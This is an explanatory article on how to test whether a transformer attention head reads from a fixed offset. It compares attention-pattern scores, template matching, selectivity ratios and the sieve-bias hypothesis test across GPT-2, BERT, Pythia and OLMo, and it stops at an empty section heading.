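# Testing whether a transformer attention head reads from a fixed offset

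## What it means for a head to read from a fixed offset

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a vector for each position in the sequence, which it updates layer by layer. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, and even a model as small as GPT-2 small has 144 of them. In some heads, the source position depends on content. For example, the object of a sentence receives information from its verb. Other heads appear to fetch information from the token a fixed number of places back, usually one, at every position and whatever the text.

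A head that always reads from the same distance back is called a fixed-offset head, or a previous-token head when that distance is one. It can be hard to establish that a particular head does this, partly because people use the phrase "reads from the previous token" for three separate claims: one about where the head's attention weights lie, one about what the head copies, and one about what the rest of the model does with the copy.

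### How one attention head works

If each word in the sentence "Rain fell on the roof" is one token, the tokens occupy positions 1 to 5. At each position the model holds a vector that starts out as a learned representation of the token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer removes it.

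Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four learned weight matrices. Two of them produce a query at the reading position, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key at each position that the head might read from, $k_j = W_K x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives a score for the pair, and a function named softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

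Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which sets every weight on a later position to zero because a model trained to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The attention pattern is the full grid of weights, with one row for each reading position and one column for each position read from.

The other two matrices determine what travels. The head multiplies each visible $x_j$ by $W_V$, averages the results with the weights in row $i$, multiplies by $W_O$ and adds the outcome to the residual stream at $i$:

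$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query and key weights always act together, as the product $W_Q^T W_K$, and so do the output and value weights, as $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there. Because the two are separable, an analyst can record a head's attention pattern, freeze it, and study the copying as a linear function of the input.

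### The ideal previous-token head

The offset between a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$ is $i - j$. For the five-token sentence, a perfect previous-token head would have this pattern:

| Reading position | Rain | fell | on | the | roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

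From the second row down, all the weight is on the diagonal just below the main one, so the head's output at position $i$ is $W_O W_V x_{i-1}$. In the first row, "Rain" has no predecessor and the weights must still sum to 1, so the head can only attend to "Rain" itself. This row is the same for every head in every causal model, so it provides no evidence about whether a head reads from a fixed offset.

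Trained heads only approximate this table, because softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the previous token's score, after division by $\sqrt{d}$, exceeds every other score by 5. That token receives about 97% of the weight at position 5, but about 60% at position 100, where it competes with 99 other tokens instead of 4. A head with the same margin at every position can therefore look sharper on short texts than on long ones.

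A fixed-offset head is defined by its routing, meaning which position's information it moves to which. In the ideal case, routing depends only on position, so replacing all five words would leave the table unchanged. Other heads can produce the same diagonal for different reasons. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as measuring line width by attending from one newline to the one before. On ordinary text, the head also attends between pieces of a split year or word. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head often attends from "ability" back to "interpret". Both behaviours put the attention at offset 1, but they depend on content. When the researchers varied the year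 in a fixed prompt, strong attention appeared only for 1000 to 1986. If the head were tested only on eighteenth-century dates, it could be mistaken for a previous-token head.

Routing can depend on position only if the model has position information, and a dot product between two word representations contains none. A positional encoding supplies it. Learned absolute encodings, as in GPT-2, add a trained vector for each position to the token's representation, and the QK circuit must then compute the difference between two positions. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so position enters the dot product only through $i - j$. Attention with linear biases (ALiBi) uses no position vectors and subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to $i - j$. This penalty favours nearby tokens, and the current token most of all, so it does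 not produce a previous-token head by itself.

Real attention patterns also contain weight that has little to do with offsets. Each row must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head, and in that case the weight very often goes to the first token. Researchers now call such a position an attention sink. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that 57% of all attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and over 97% in some heads. They called this null attention and excluded it from their analysis. In the table above, a pure sink and a pure previous-token head have identical rows for "Rain" and "fell" and first differ at "on".

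### From translation models to language models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the encoders of models that translate English into Russian, German and French. The encoder is the half of the model that processes the source sentence. They labelled a head positional if its largest weight fell on one specific relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice that position was always the token immediately before or after. Heads could attend to the next token because an encoder has no causal mask. The average largest weight exceeded 0.8 in every positional head they found.

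A month later, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported similar heads in BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. Across 1,000 Wikipedia segments, four of its 144 heads gave on average more than half their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. This standard is fairly loose, since a head can meet it and still send nearly half its attention elsewhere.

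For decoder models, which do have the mask, Vig and Belinkov published a picture of layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 small attending to the previous token, and that head has been the standard example since. They also measured how much each head's pattern changed from text to text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Layer 4, head 11 scored 0.004, which made it the most position-focused head in the model. It also had the highest agreement of any head with grammatical dependencies, 0.42. In their corpus, a token has a 42% chance of standing in a grammatical relation with its neighbour, so a head that always attends to the previous token will score 0.42 even if it ignores grammar. An analyst who had only the grammar score might well have mistaken this head for one that tracks syntax.

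Elhage and colleagues then showed a previous-token head working as part of a larger mechanism. In a two-layer model without feed-forward layers, they found a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back, and they traced its output into second-layer heads. They also noted that heads with offset 1 are common while heads with offset 2 are not. They suggested that two previous-token steps already reach two tokens back, which leaves little for an offset-2 head to add. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the literature on fixed offsets is mostly about offset 1.

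### Pattern, information moved and use

The first of the three claims is that the head's attention weights lie on the same diagonal across texts. This claim is only about the attention pattern, so observed patterns are direct evidence for or against it. Texts in which position and content favor different tokens can distinguish a positional rule from a content-based rule that happens to produce the same pattern, and the QK weights can show how the rule arises.

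The attention pattern cannot establish the stronger claim that the head moves the earlier token's information to the later position, because each weight multiplies a vector and the vectors differ in length. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous token, where the OV circuit produces a vector of length 0.1, and 0.1 on another token, where the vector has length 5. The previous token then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the other token one of length 0.5. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe ignoring these lengths as the main limitation of relying on attention weights. To account for vector length, Elhage and colleagues scale each weight by the length of the value vector at the source. Positions that a head attends to by default tend to have short value vectors, so they are less prominent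 in the scaled pattern.

Even then, we don't know what the information is. By layer 4 the residual stream at "the" holds more than the word "the", since earlier layers have added to it, and the OV circuit may copy any part of that mixture. Finding out which part requires examining the OV weights or the head's output. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines the output using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as sums of a few recurring components, or features. For layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 small, all the features that the study examined were consistent with a previous-token head. This is independent evidence for Vig and Belinkov's picture, though it depends on interpreting the features correctly. A head that reads from a fixed offset can also carry fairly rich content. In the visualisation tool *exBERT*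 (2019), a search on the word "of" in one BERT head returned 50 matches, and in all 50 the head attended to the following word. The matches also tended to share the grammatical category of "of" and to come before a possessive such as "his" or "her".

The last claim is that the rest of the model uses what the head delivers. A head can write information that no later component reads. Clark and colleagues found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to a separator token, but their gradient measurements indicate that slightly changing this attention barely affects the model's output. The most direct evidence of use comes from removing or replacing the head's output and measuring how much worse the model performs. Voita and colleagues did a version of this by training their translation model to switch off as many encoder heads as possible while preserving translation quality.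 Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points, and heads with positional and syntactic roles were removed last. This is good evidence that positional heads matter in those models, although the encoder kept training as heads were removed and could adapt. Some of the remaining positional heads began to track syntax as well.

A null result from an intervention is hard to interpret. If two heads both supply the previous token, removing only one may barely change the model's output, even though the model relies on the pair. A large effect can also mislead, because the head may have several behaviours and the effect may come from one unrelated to its offset.

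The best-known use of previous-token heads is to support induction heads, which continue repetitions. After "Ada Lovelace" has occurred once, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to follow a second "Ada". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output raises the model's score for that token.

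The difficult part for an induction head is attending to the right token. At the second "Ada" it has to attend to "Lovelace", but the residual stream at "Lovelace" initially contains no information about the preceding word. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds that information. The induction head's key at "Lovelace" and its query at the second "Ada" then both reflect "Ada", so they match and produce a high score. This use by a later head of what an earlier one wrote is called composition. Elhage and colleagues present it as the minimal way to build an induction head, but there are others. Models that keep position vectors in the residual stream can use a second method, and a corrected version of the paper's analysis showed that two of its induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head's attention pattern doesn't show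 any of this, because it would be the same even if no later component used its output.

### Four statistical terms

Real heads fall short of the ideal table, so researchers have to decide whether a head gives the previous token more attention than they would expect from a head with no preference for it. The null hypothesis specifies that expected amount. One simple version assumes that a head spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can see. On the five-token sentence, such a head gives the previous token 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of its attention in rows two to five, an average of 32%. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is about 4%.

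The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as extreme as the observed one. It is often mistaken for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A false positive occurs when a test rejects a true null hypothesis. Rejecting whenever the p-value is below 0.05 gives each test up to a 5% chance of a false positive if its null hypothesis is true. Effect size is how large the departure from the null hypothesis is, regardless of how certain it is. With enough 100-token texts, a head that gives the previous token 6% of its attention can differ from the even-spread figure of 4% with a tiny p-value, even though 94% of its attention goes to other tokens. Rejecting a null hypothesis also doesn't establish the favoured explanation, because a head with a mild preference for recent tokens of any kind would lead the test to reject the even-spread null just as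 decisively.

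## Scores computed from attention patterns

For a 256-token text, each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads produces an attention pattern with 32,896 weights on visible positions. Researchers search for previous-token heads by reducing each pattern to an offset score, a single number for how much attention the head gives to a chosen offset. Several such scores are in use, and they differ mainly in how they treat attention to other offsets, so a head can rank near the top on one score and miss the cut-off on another.

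Three invented heads show where the scores disagree. Each reads texts of 256 tokens.

- Head A gives 0.6 of its attention to the previous token at every position and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the remaining visible positions.
- Head B gives all its attention to the previous token at 60% of positions. At the other 40% it gives the previous token nothing and the first token everything.
- Head C gives 0.3 to the previous token and 0.5 to the first token at every position, and spreads the last 0.2 evenly.

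The figures below exclude the opening positions, where the previous token can also be the first token. At this sequence length, including those positions would barely change the results.

### Averages and largest weights

The simplest score is the mean weight on a diagonal. For offset $k$ and a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$M_k = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{T} A_{i,\,i-k}$$

The sum starts at $k+1$ because earlier positions have no token $k$ places back. Clark and colleagues used this kind of mean to count previous-token heads in BERT.

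Different arrangements of weight along the diagonal can produce the same high mean. Heads A and B both have $M_1 = 0.6$, although A behaves the same way everywhere and B switches between two behaviours, so no threshold on the mean can separate them. The standard deviation of the individual weights can, since it is 0 for A and 0.49 for B. A histogram of the weights would also show the difference, with one spike for A and two for B. This matters because a switch like B's often depends on content, which would disqualify B as a fixed-offset head.

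A second score counts positions and ignores the size of the weights. It is the share of positions at which the chosen offset receives the largest weight in its row:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{T-k}\,\#\{\, i > k : A_{i,\,i-k} > A_{ij} \text{ for every other } j \,\}$$

In 2019, Voita and colleagues applied a rule to translation encoders that amounts to $S_k \ge 0.9$. Head A passes with a score of 100% and Head B fails with 60%, so this rule separates two heads that the mean cannot. Head C scores 0% because the first token gets more attention than the previous token in every row.

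This score counts a narrow win as much as a complete one. A head that always gives 0.10 to the previous token and 0.09 to each of ten other tokens scores 100%, although 90% of its attention goes elsewhere. Voita and colleagues' positional heads also had large average weights, so anyone using the 90% rule needs to check those too. The rule also works rather poorly for models with strong attention sinks. In GPT-2 small, for example, it can reject a head that gives the previous token a substantial, constant share of its attention.

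### Comparing one diagonal with the others

A looser rule accepts a head if $M_1$ is larger than the mean weight on every other diagonal. By this rule, 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads count as previous-token heads. The rule sets no minimum, so a head that averages 0.05 on the previous token and 0.04 on its next-highest offset qualifies. The count therefore does not establish that nearly half the heads fetch information from the previous token.

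To rank these heads, one can divide the second-largest diagonal mean by the largest:

$$R = \frac{\text{second-largest } M_k}{\text{largest } M_k}$$

A value of $R$ near 0 means no other offset comes close, and a value near 1 means two offsets are almost tied. $R$ is roughly 0.01 for layer 4, head 11, and roughly 0.5 for layer 3, head 3, which is also among the ten best.

The ratio compares only the two offsets that receive the most attention, so a ratio of 0.01 does not mean that 99% of the attention goes to the previous token. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the previous token and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over 250 other offsets also has a ratio of about 0.01.

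Attention sinks cause another problem because attention to the first token fills a column of the pattern, and that column crosses every diagonal once. Diagonals for large offsets have few cells. In a 256-token text, offset 255 has only one, where the last token attends to the first. For head C, that cell holds 0.5, so the mean for offset 255 is 0.5, higher than the 0.3 for offset 1. Taken literally, the rule would describe C as a head that reads from 255 tokens back. If the analyst compares only offsets 0 to 10, C becomes a previous-token head with a ratio of about 0.03, close to A's 0.02. Anyone repeating the count of 69 therefore has to state which offsets they compared.

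### Matching a pattern against a template

TransformerLens (2025), a software library for inspecting the internals of language models, includes a function that compares a head's pattern with a template. For previous-token heads, the template $D$ has a 1 in every cell just below the main diagonal and 0 everywhere else. The user can choose between two measures of agreement:

$$\text{mul} = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij} D_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \text{abs} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{ij} \lvert A_{ij} - D_{ij} \rvert$$

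The "mul" measure is the fraction of the head's attention that falls on the template's cells. The "abs" measure is based on the total difference between the pattern and the template, and runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for a perfect match. The documentation for the *transformer_lens.head_detector* module recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise work, because "abs" can test a graded prediction. If the prediction is that a head will give 0.2 to one token and 0.8 to another, "abs" rises as the head gets closer to that split. With a template that simply marks both tokens, "mul" gives the same result for any split between them.

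For a plain previous-token template, however, this advantage disappears. Let $a_i$ be the weight on the previous token in row $i$. The pattern falls short of the template by $1 - a_i$ in that one cell and exceeds it by $1 - a_i$ in the other cells together, because the row sums to 1. Each row after the first therefore contributes $2(1 - a_i)$, and adding up the rows gives

$$\text{abs} = 2 \cdot \text{mul} - \frac{T-1}{T}$$

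At a fixed text length, the two measures rank all heads identically, and both rank them by $M_1$. Reporting both adds no evidence.

The first row, which is the same for every head, also slightly distorts both measures. The template has no 1 in that row, so even the ideal head scores 0.8 on each measure in the five-token sentence "Rain fell on the roof". Excluding either attention to the first token or attention to the current token raises the ideal head's score to 1.

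These options do much more than tidy up the first row. For "mul", excluding the first token sets its whole column to zero before the division, so the score becomes the previous token's share of whatever attention is left. For "abs", the option only removes that column's differences from the sum. The three invented heads then look quite different:

| Measure | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
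| mul, nothing excluded | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| mul, first token excluded | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| abs, nothing excluded | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| abs, first token excluded | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With the first token excluded, "mul" gives head B a perfect score, because the 40% of positions where B ignores the previous token drop out of the calculation. Head C ties with A. These results are correct if the question is where a head attends when it isn't attending to the sink. But a reader who sees a score of 1.0 will probably assume that the head reads from the previous token at every position, which B does not. For a head that splits its attention evenly between the current and previous tokens, excluding the current token similarly raises the "mul" score from about 0.5 to 1.0.

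The function can also use different settings from the ones the user chose. In the February 2025 code, TransformerLens scores each text in a list separately and averages the results. If the user requests a template by name, such as "previous_token_head", the function doesn't pass the chosen options to the separate runs. It uses "mul" with nothing excluded, without warning. Excluding tokens under "mul" also appears to overwrite the stored attention pattern, so a second score from the same stored run would inherit the exclusion. Scoring a single text from a fresh run with the same options is an easy way to check for both problems.

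### The selectivity ratio and its baseline

The scores so far measure attention on a scale with a fixed top. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, instead compares a head's attention to a target with the attention that an average position would get. The study covers language models from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. For most of them, Xu feeds in 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens and measures attention from the last position to six kinds of target, including the previous token, the first token and the current token. The printed formula for selectivity is

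$$\text{sel} = \frac{\text{attention to the target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

where $k$ is here the number of target positions, which is 1 for the previous token. The denominator is roughly what each position would receive if the head spread its attention evenly.

A head belongs to the class for which its selectivity is highest, provided that value is at least 30. The previous-token circuit, the group of heads that Xu later removes together, consists of the heads in the previous-token class with a selectivity of at least 100. Xu chose the corresponding threshold for induction heads, 50, by removing heads from a model and watching its performance, but justifies the higher previous-token threshold only by saying that previous-token values run larger. Lowering the previous-token threshold from 100 to 50 increases the circuit from 8 heads to 13 in Pythia 1B, from 9 to 11 in OLMo 1B and from 8 to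 12 in OLMoE 1B-7B, the three largest models in the study.

By the printed formula, heads A and B both score 153 and head C scores 76.5, even though C puts only 30% of its attention on the previous token and fails the largest-weight rule at every position. In 256-token sequences, the threshold of 30 corresponds to 12% of a head's attention and the threshold of 100 to 39%. The class rule classifies C as a first-token head because its selectivity for the first token is 127.5. But Xu also uses a screen that ignores the best class and accepts every head above a threshold for one target. At a threshold of 50, that screen would accept C as a previous-token head.

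Xu's published scores can't have come from the printed formula. Attention weights never exceed 1, so a previous-token score on 256-token sequences can't exceed 255. Xu reports scores of 27,776 for a head in a 124-million-parameter model, 10,477 for one in OLMo 1B and 98 million for layer 3, head 5 of Pythia 1B.

Other parts of the work suggest that the denominator, which Xu calls a "uniform-other baseline", was measured separately for each head. For the 51-million-parameter model, the paper lists a baseline for each head, and the values vary between 0.003 and 0.004, so the baseline was not a constant. Dividing by these values reproduces the published ratios. For example, one head gives 0.228 of its attention to the target, and dividing that by 0.003 gives the reported 76. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) adds that the baseline in early training checkpoints of Pythia 1B was too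 small for 16-bit numbers, which left the ratios undefined. This is strange, because heads in a barely trained model should spread their attention fairly evenly. But a fixed baseline of 1/255, or about 0.004, could not have caused the problem, since the smallest positive 16-bit number is about 0.00000006. A third paper in the series, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), also describes mean attention to the target relative to a uniform-other baseline.

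The likeliest explanation is that Xu divided by the head's own average attention to the other positions. This remains an inference, and the descriptions don't settle which positions enter the average. If all 255 others do, a head with weight $a$ on the previous token scores

$$\text{sel} = \frac{a}{(1-a)/255} = 255 \cdot \frac{a}{1-a}$$

This version has no upper limit, because the denominator shrinks to nothing as $a$ approaches 1. It also lets us convert the published scores back into approximate attention weights. These are the four highest previous-token scores that Xu lists for each of the three largest models:

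| Model | Reported selectivity | Implied weight on the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 98 million; 1.1 million; 770; 374 | 99.9997%; 99.98%; 75%; 59% |
| OLMo 1B | 10,477; 654; 486; 239 | 98%; 72%; 66%; 48% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5,178; 2,369; 2,088; 605 | 95%; 90%; 89%; 70% |

The top head in Pythia 1B has a score more than 9,000 times that of the top head in OLMo 1B, but their attention differs by only about two percentage points. The ratio magnifies differences between nearly perfect heads, even though these differences hardly affect the heads' output. It magnifies the difference between 48% and 72% much less, although that difference matters. Under this reading, a selectivity of 100 also requires only 28% of the head's attention, less than the printed formula implies.

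If the first token counts among the other positions, head A would now score about 380 and head C about 110. If it does not, C's baseline falls and C also scores about 380, tying with A as it did under TransformerLens' first-token option. B would have a baseline of zero and no defined score. A published selectivity is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the positions in its baseline, as are related ratios such as the sieve bias score.

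### How length, text and the first token change a score

In the earlier example of a head with a constant margin, the previous token's score before softmax exceeded every other score by 5. The head's weights do not change from one text to another, but its offset scores do:

| Text length | Mean weight on the previous token | Printed selectivity at the last position | Selectivity against the head's own baseline |
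|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.91 | 26 | 148 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 94 | 148 |
| 1,024 | 0.30 | 130 | 148 |

The mean falls as length increases, but the printed selectivity rises because its denominator, the even share, falls faster. At 256 tokens, this head would pass a test that requires half its attention and fail one that requires a selectivity of 100. At 1,024 tokens, it would fail the first test and pass the second.

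Dividing by the head's own baseline removes the effect of length if the margin is constant. All the weights in a row share the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio and leaves $e^5$, or 148, for any number of tokens. This is an advantage of the undocumented version over the printed one, and a reason to report the logarithm, which for this head is the margin of 5. A head whose scores fade with distance, or one with an attention sink, will still give different values at different lengths.

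Scores also depend on the choice of texts. In Pythia 160M, the share of heads that count as first-token heads at the threshold of 30 falls from 43% on synthetic sequences to 15% on natural text. In Pythia 410M, it rises from 58% to 69%. Since every row sums to 1, a change in attention to the first token changes how much goes to other positions, often including the previous token. Even layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 small locates the previous token less reliably when two neighbouring tokens are identical, so a text with many immediate repetitions would probably lower its score.

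A score can also depend on which position in the text the analyst uses. Xu classified 30 heads of the 124-million-parameter model from the last position only, then repeated the classification at five positions between 50 and 255. Of the nine heads with the previous-token label, seven kept it at all five. Most of the changes were between the previous-token class and the current-token class. A label from a single position therefore seems to be right most of the time, but with two failures in nine, averaging over positions is worthwhile, especially as it requires no additional runs of the model.

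The score can include or exclude the first token, and neither choice is always correct. Including it measures how much of the head's total attention goes to the previous token. If it is excluded, the score measures how the head distributes the rest of its attention. For a head like C the two scores are 0.3 and 0.6. Reporting both is best because the difference shows how much the head attends to the first token. Renormalised scores also become unstable when little attention remains. A head with 0.98 of its attention on the first token and 0.015 on the previous one scores 0.75 after exclusion, but that score is based on only 2% of its attention.

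None of these adjustments can correct for a template that describes the wrong behaviour. The HeadVis article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the usual score for induction heads, which requires an exact earlier match of the current token, misses heads in later layers that match on something other than the literal token. A previous-token score has the same limitation. If a head reads from the previous word and that word is three tokens long, its attention may land at offset 2 or 3, which the score doesn't count.

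### A class of heads or a matter of degree

The count of 69 heads in GPT-2 small doesn't show whether previous-token heads are a distinct kind of component or the heads at the upper end of a continuous scale. Published work supports both views.

The best evidence that fixed-offset heads are a distinct kind comes from how heads develop during training. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers and sorted its heads by their behaviour at the end of training. The types included heads that strongly and systematically attend to the previous token, heads that do so for the current token, and induction heads. The remaining heads mostly help to predict common token sequences. They also tracked a measure of each head's complexity throughout training,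 based on how much the model's loss rises when the head's weights are slightly disturbed. Clustering the heads by these curves alone recovered the same types. This is more convincing than a gap in an attention score, because the curves do not come from attention patterns. However, the study covers only one small architecture, which may have fewer intermediate heads than a large model.

Xu makes a stronger claim about larger models, that each has exactly one head with extreme previous-token selectivity. In the three models of 124 to 410 million parameters, these heads score between about 24,000 and 82,000. The 1B-class models fit the claim less well. In the conversion above, OLMo 1B does have one head at 98%, with the next at 72%, but Pythia 1B has two nearly perfect heads, and OLMoE 1B-7B has three between 89% and 95%, with no obvious place to draw a line. The best head in Pythia 1B has almost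 90 times the selectivity score of the runner-up, yet the two are practically the same in terms of attention, so some of the apparent classes are products of the selectivity scale.

Heads with several roles are also hard to assign to a single class. Layer 11, head 14 of Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target, so a scheme that allows one label per head would classify it as a first-token head and omit its induction role. Class membership can also change during training. Xu applied the induction threshold to successive checkpoints of three models and found that the heads above it when the circuit first formed overlapped with the final set by only about a third. This shows that a head can cross a threshold in either direction as training continues, though previous-token heads may be more stable than the induction heads Xu studied.

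The attention scores suggest that reading from a fixed offset is a matter of degree, though each model has a few heads that would pass any reasonable threshold. In GPT-2 small, layer 4, head 11 is a previous-token head by every score described here. Dozens of heads score lower, and whether they get the label depends on the formula, the cut-off and the treatment of the first token. A paper that reports only the label therefore omits most of what it measured.

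## Testing a score across many texts

A head's offset score depends on the texts used to measure it. A transformer computes the same attention weights every time it processes the same text, so sampling variation in the score comes entirely from the choice of texts. If a head gives the previous token 60% of its attention on 100 Wikipedia extracts, a researcher needs to know how much that figure might change on another 100.

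Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, were apparently the first to test a head's role with a formal hypothesis test. They objected that earlier work on BERT used a different score and cut-off for each role, and averaged scores over many texts without checking how much they varied from text to text. Their test handles sampling variation correctly in one important respect, but it can't show that a head reads from a fixed offset.

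### The attention sieve and the sieve bias score

For each of four roles, Pande and colleagues define an attention sieve, the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to from a given position. The local sieve contains five tokens, the current one and the two on either side. It includes later tokens because BERT has no causal mask. The syntactic sieve contains the tokens that a parser links grammatically to the current one, the block sieve contains the tokens in the same sentence, and the delimiter sieve contains BERT's special marker tokens.

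Sieves differ in size, so the score divides the average weight on a sieve token by the average weight on any token in the text. For position $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens, with sieve $S_i$, the sieve bias score is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} A_{ij}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j} A_{ij}} = \frac{T}{|S_i|}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the head's total attention to the sieve. The second form follows because the weights in a row sum to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

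The researchers trained a BERT model with 144 heads and fine-tuned copies of it on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Two of the tasks involve detecting paraphrases, one pairs questions with text, and one concerns sentiment. For each task they ran 1,000 test sequences through the matching copy and computed one score per sequence for every head and role. The null hypothesis is that the mean score over all such sequences is at most 3. If $\bar\beta$ is the sample mean and $s$ the standard deviation of the 1,000 scores, the test statistic is

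$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - 3}{s/\sqrt{1000}}$$

The test is one-tailed, so only mean scores above 3 count against the null hypothesis. A head receives the role if its $z$ is above about 1.645, which gives a p-value below 0.05. Each role has its own test, so a head can hold several roles, and many syntactic heads also pass as local. On average across the tasks, 73% of heads passed as delimiter heads and 9% received no role.

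### How often the test overrules the average

Pande and colleagues distrust plain averages because a head's scores can be widely spread and skewed, with a few outliers pulling up the mean. One head in their paper averages at least 3, which would be enough to assign it a role based on the mean alone, but it fails their test. Across all heads, roles and tasks, only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95. They take this as evidence that the test gives clear results and that 3 is a reasonable threshold.

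The same figure shows that the test almost always gives the same label as checking whether the average it replaces is above 3. A sample mean above 3 always gives a one-tailed p-value below 0.5, so the labels can differ only when the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.5. At most 1.8% of cases are in that range.

The clear decisions are also weak evidence about the threshold, because they result mostly from the sample size. Suppose a head's scores have a standard deviation of 2. With 1,000 texts, its p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.95 only if its sample mean is between 2.90 and 3.10. With 25 texts, the range would be 2.34 to 3.66. Another threshold would probably have given equally extreme p-values, unless many heads had means close to it.

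The test also doesn't solve the problem of outliers, because it still tests the mean. Take a head that scores 2 on 90% of texts and 15 on the other 10%. Its mean is 3.3 and its standard deviation is 3.9, so on 1,000 texts $z$ is about 2.4 and the p-value is below 0.01. The head passes even though 90% of the texts score below the threshold of 3. Reporting the median, or the share of texts above 3, would reveal this.

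Some of the skew may come from the score itself. A head that always gives 30% of its attention to a five-token local sieve scores 1.2 on a 20-token text and 7.7 on a 128-token text. If a corpus has many short texts and a few long ones, this head's scores will be skewed, with a few high outliers.

### What a threshold of 3 requires

From the formula, a head scores above 3 when its total attention to the sieve exceeds $3|S_i|/T$. The required attention depends heavily on the length of the text:

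| Text length | Five-token local sieve | Single offset |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 15% |
| 128 | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| 512 | 2.9% | 0.6% |

With a five-token sieve, no head can score above 3 on a text of 15 tokens or fewer, because that would require more than 100% of its attention. At 128 tokens, the length the researchers used for most of their training, a head can put 88% of its attention outside the sieve and still count as local. Pande and colleagues interpret the threshold as three times the attention on tokens outside the sieve. This is nearly right for long texts, but the score's denominator also includes the sieve tokens. In a 20-token text, a head needs 75% of its attention on the sieve to reach the threshold, which gives an average sieve token nine times the attention of an average token outside it.

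A local label also can't establish an exact offset. A head gets the same local score whether it puts all its attention on the current token, puts it all on the previous token, or divides it evenly among the five sieve tokens. Pande and colleagues mention splitting the sieve into a previous side and a next side, but the previous side still combines offsets 1 and 2. The test could use a sieve containing only the previous token, but the pass mark at 128 tokens would then be 2.3% of the head's attention, which is far too low to support a claim that the head reads from that token.

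This single-offset version fails for models with a causal mask. Early positions have few tokens to attend to, so a head that attends evenly to all visible tokens gives the previous token 3.5% on average in a 128-token text. Its sieve bias score is about 4.5, so it passes as a previous-token head even though it gives that token no more weight than the other visible tokens. Dividing by the average weight on visible tokens, separately at each position, would correct this.

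The threshold was also derived from the scores under test, which is a weakness. Pande and colleagues pooled the scores of all heads and roles, found a mean of about 2.8 and rounded it up to 3. This reuse of the data probably had little effect on the false-positive rate, since there were some two million scores and the result was rounded. But passing shows only that a head scored above the average combination of head and role in the same model. If every other head attended more strongly to its sieves, the threshold would rise, and a head whose own attention had not changed could lose its label. A threshold based on a null model, or on a decision about how much attention the label should require, doesn't have this problem.

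### Statistical significance and size

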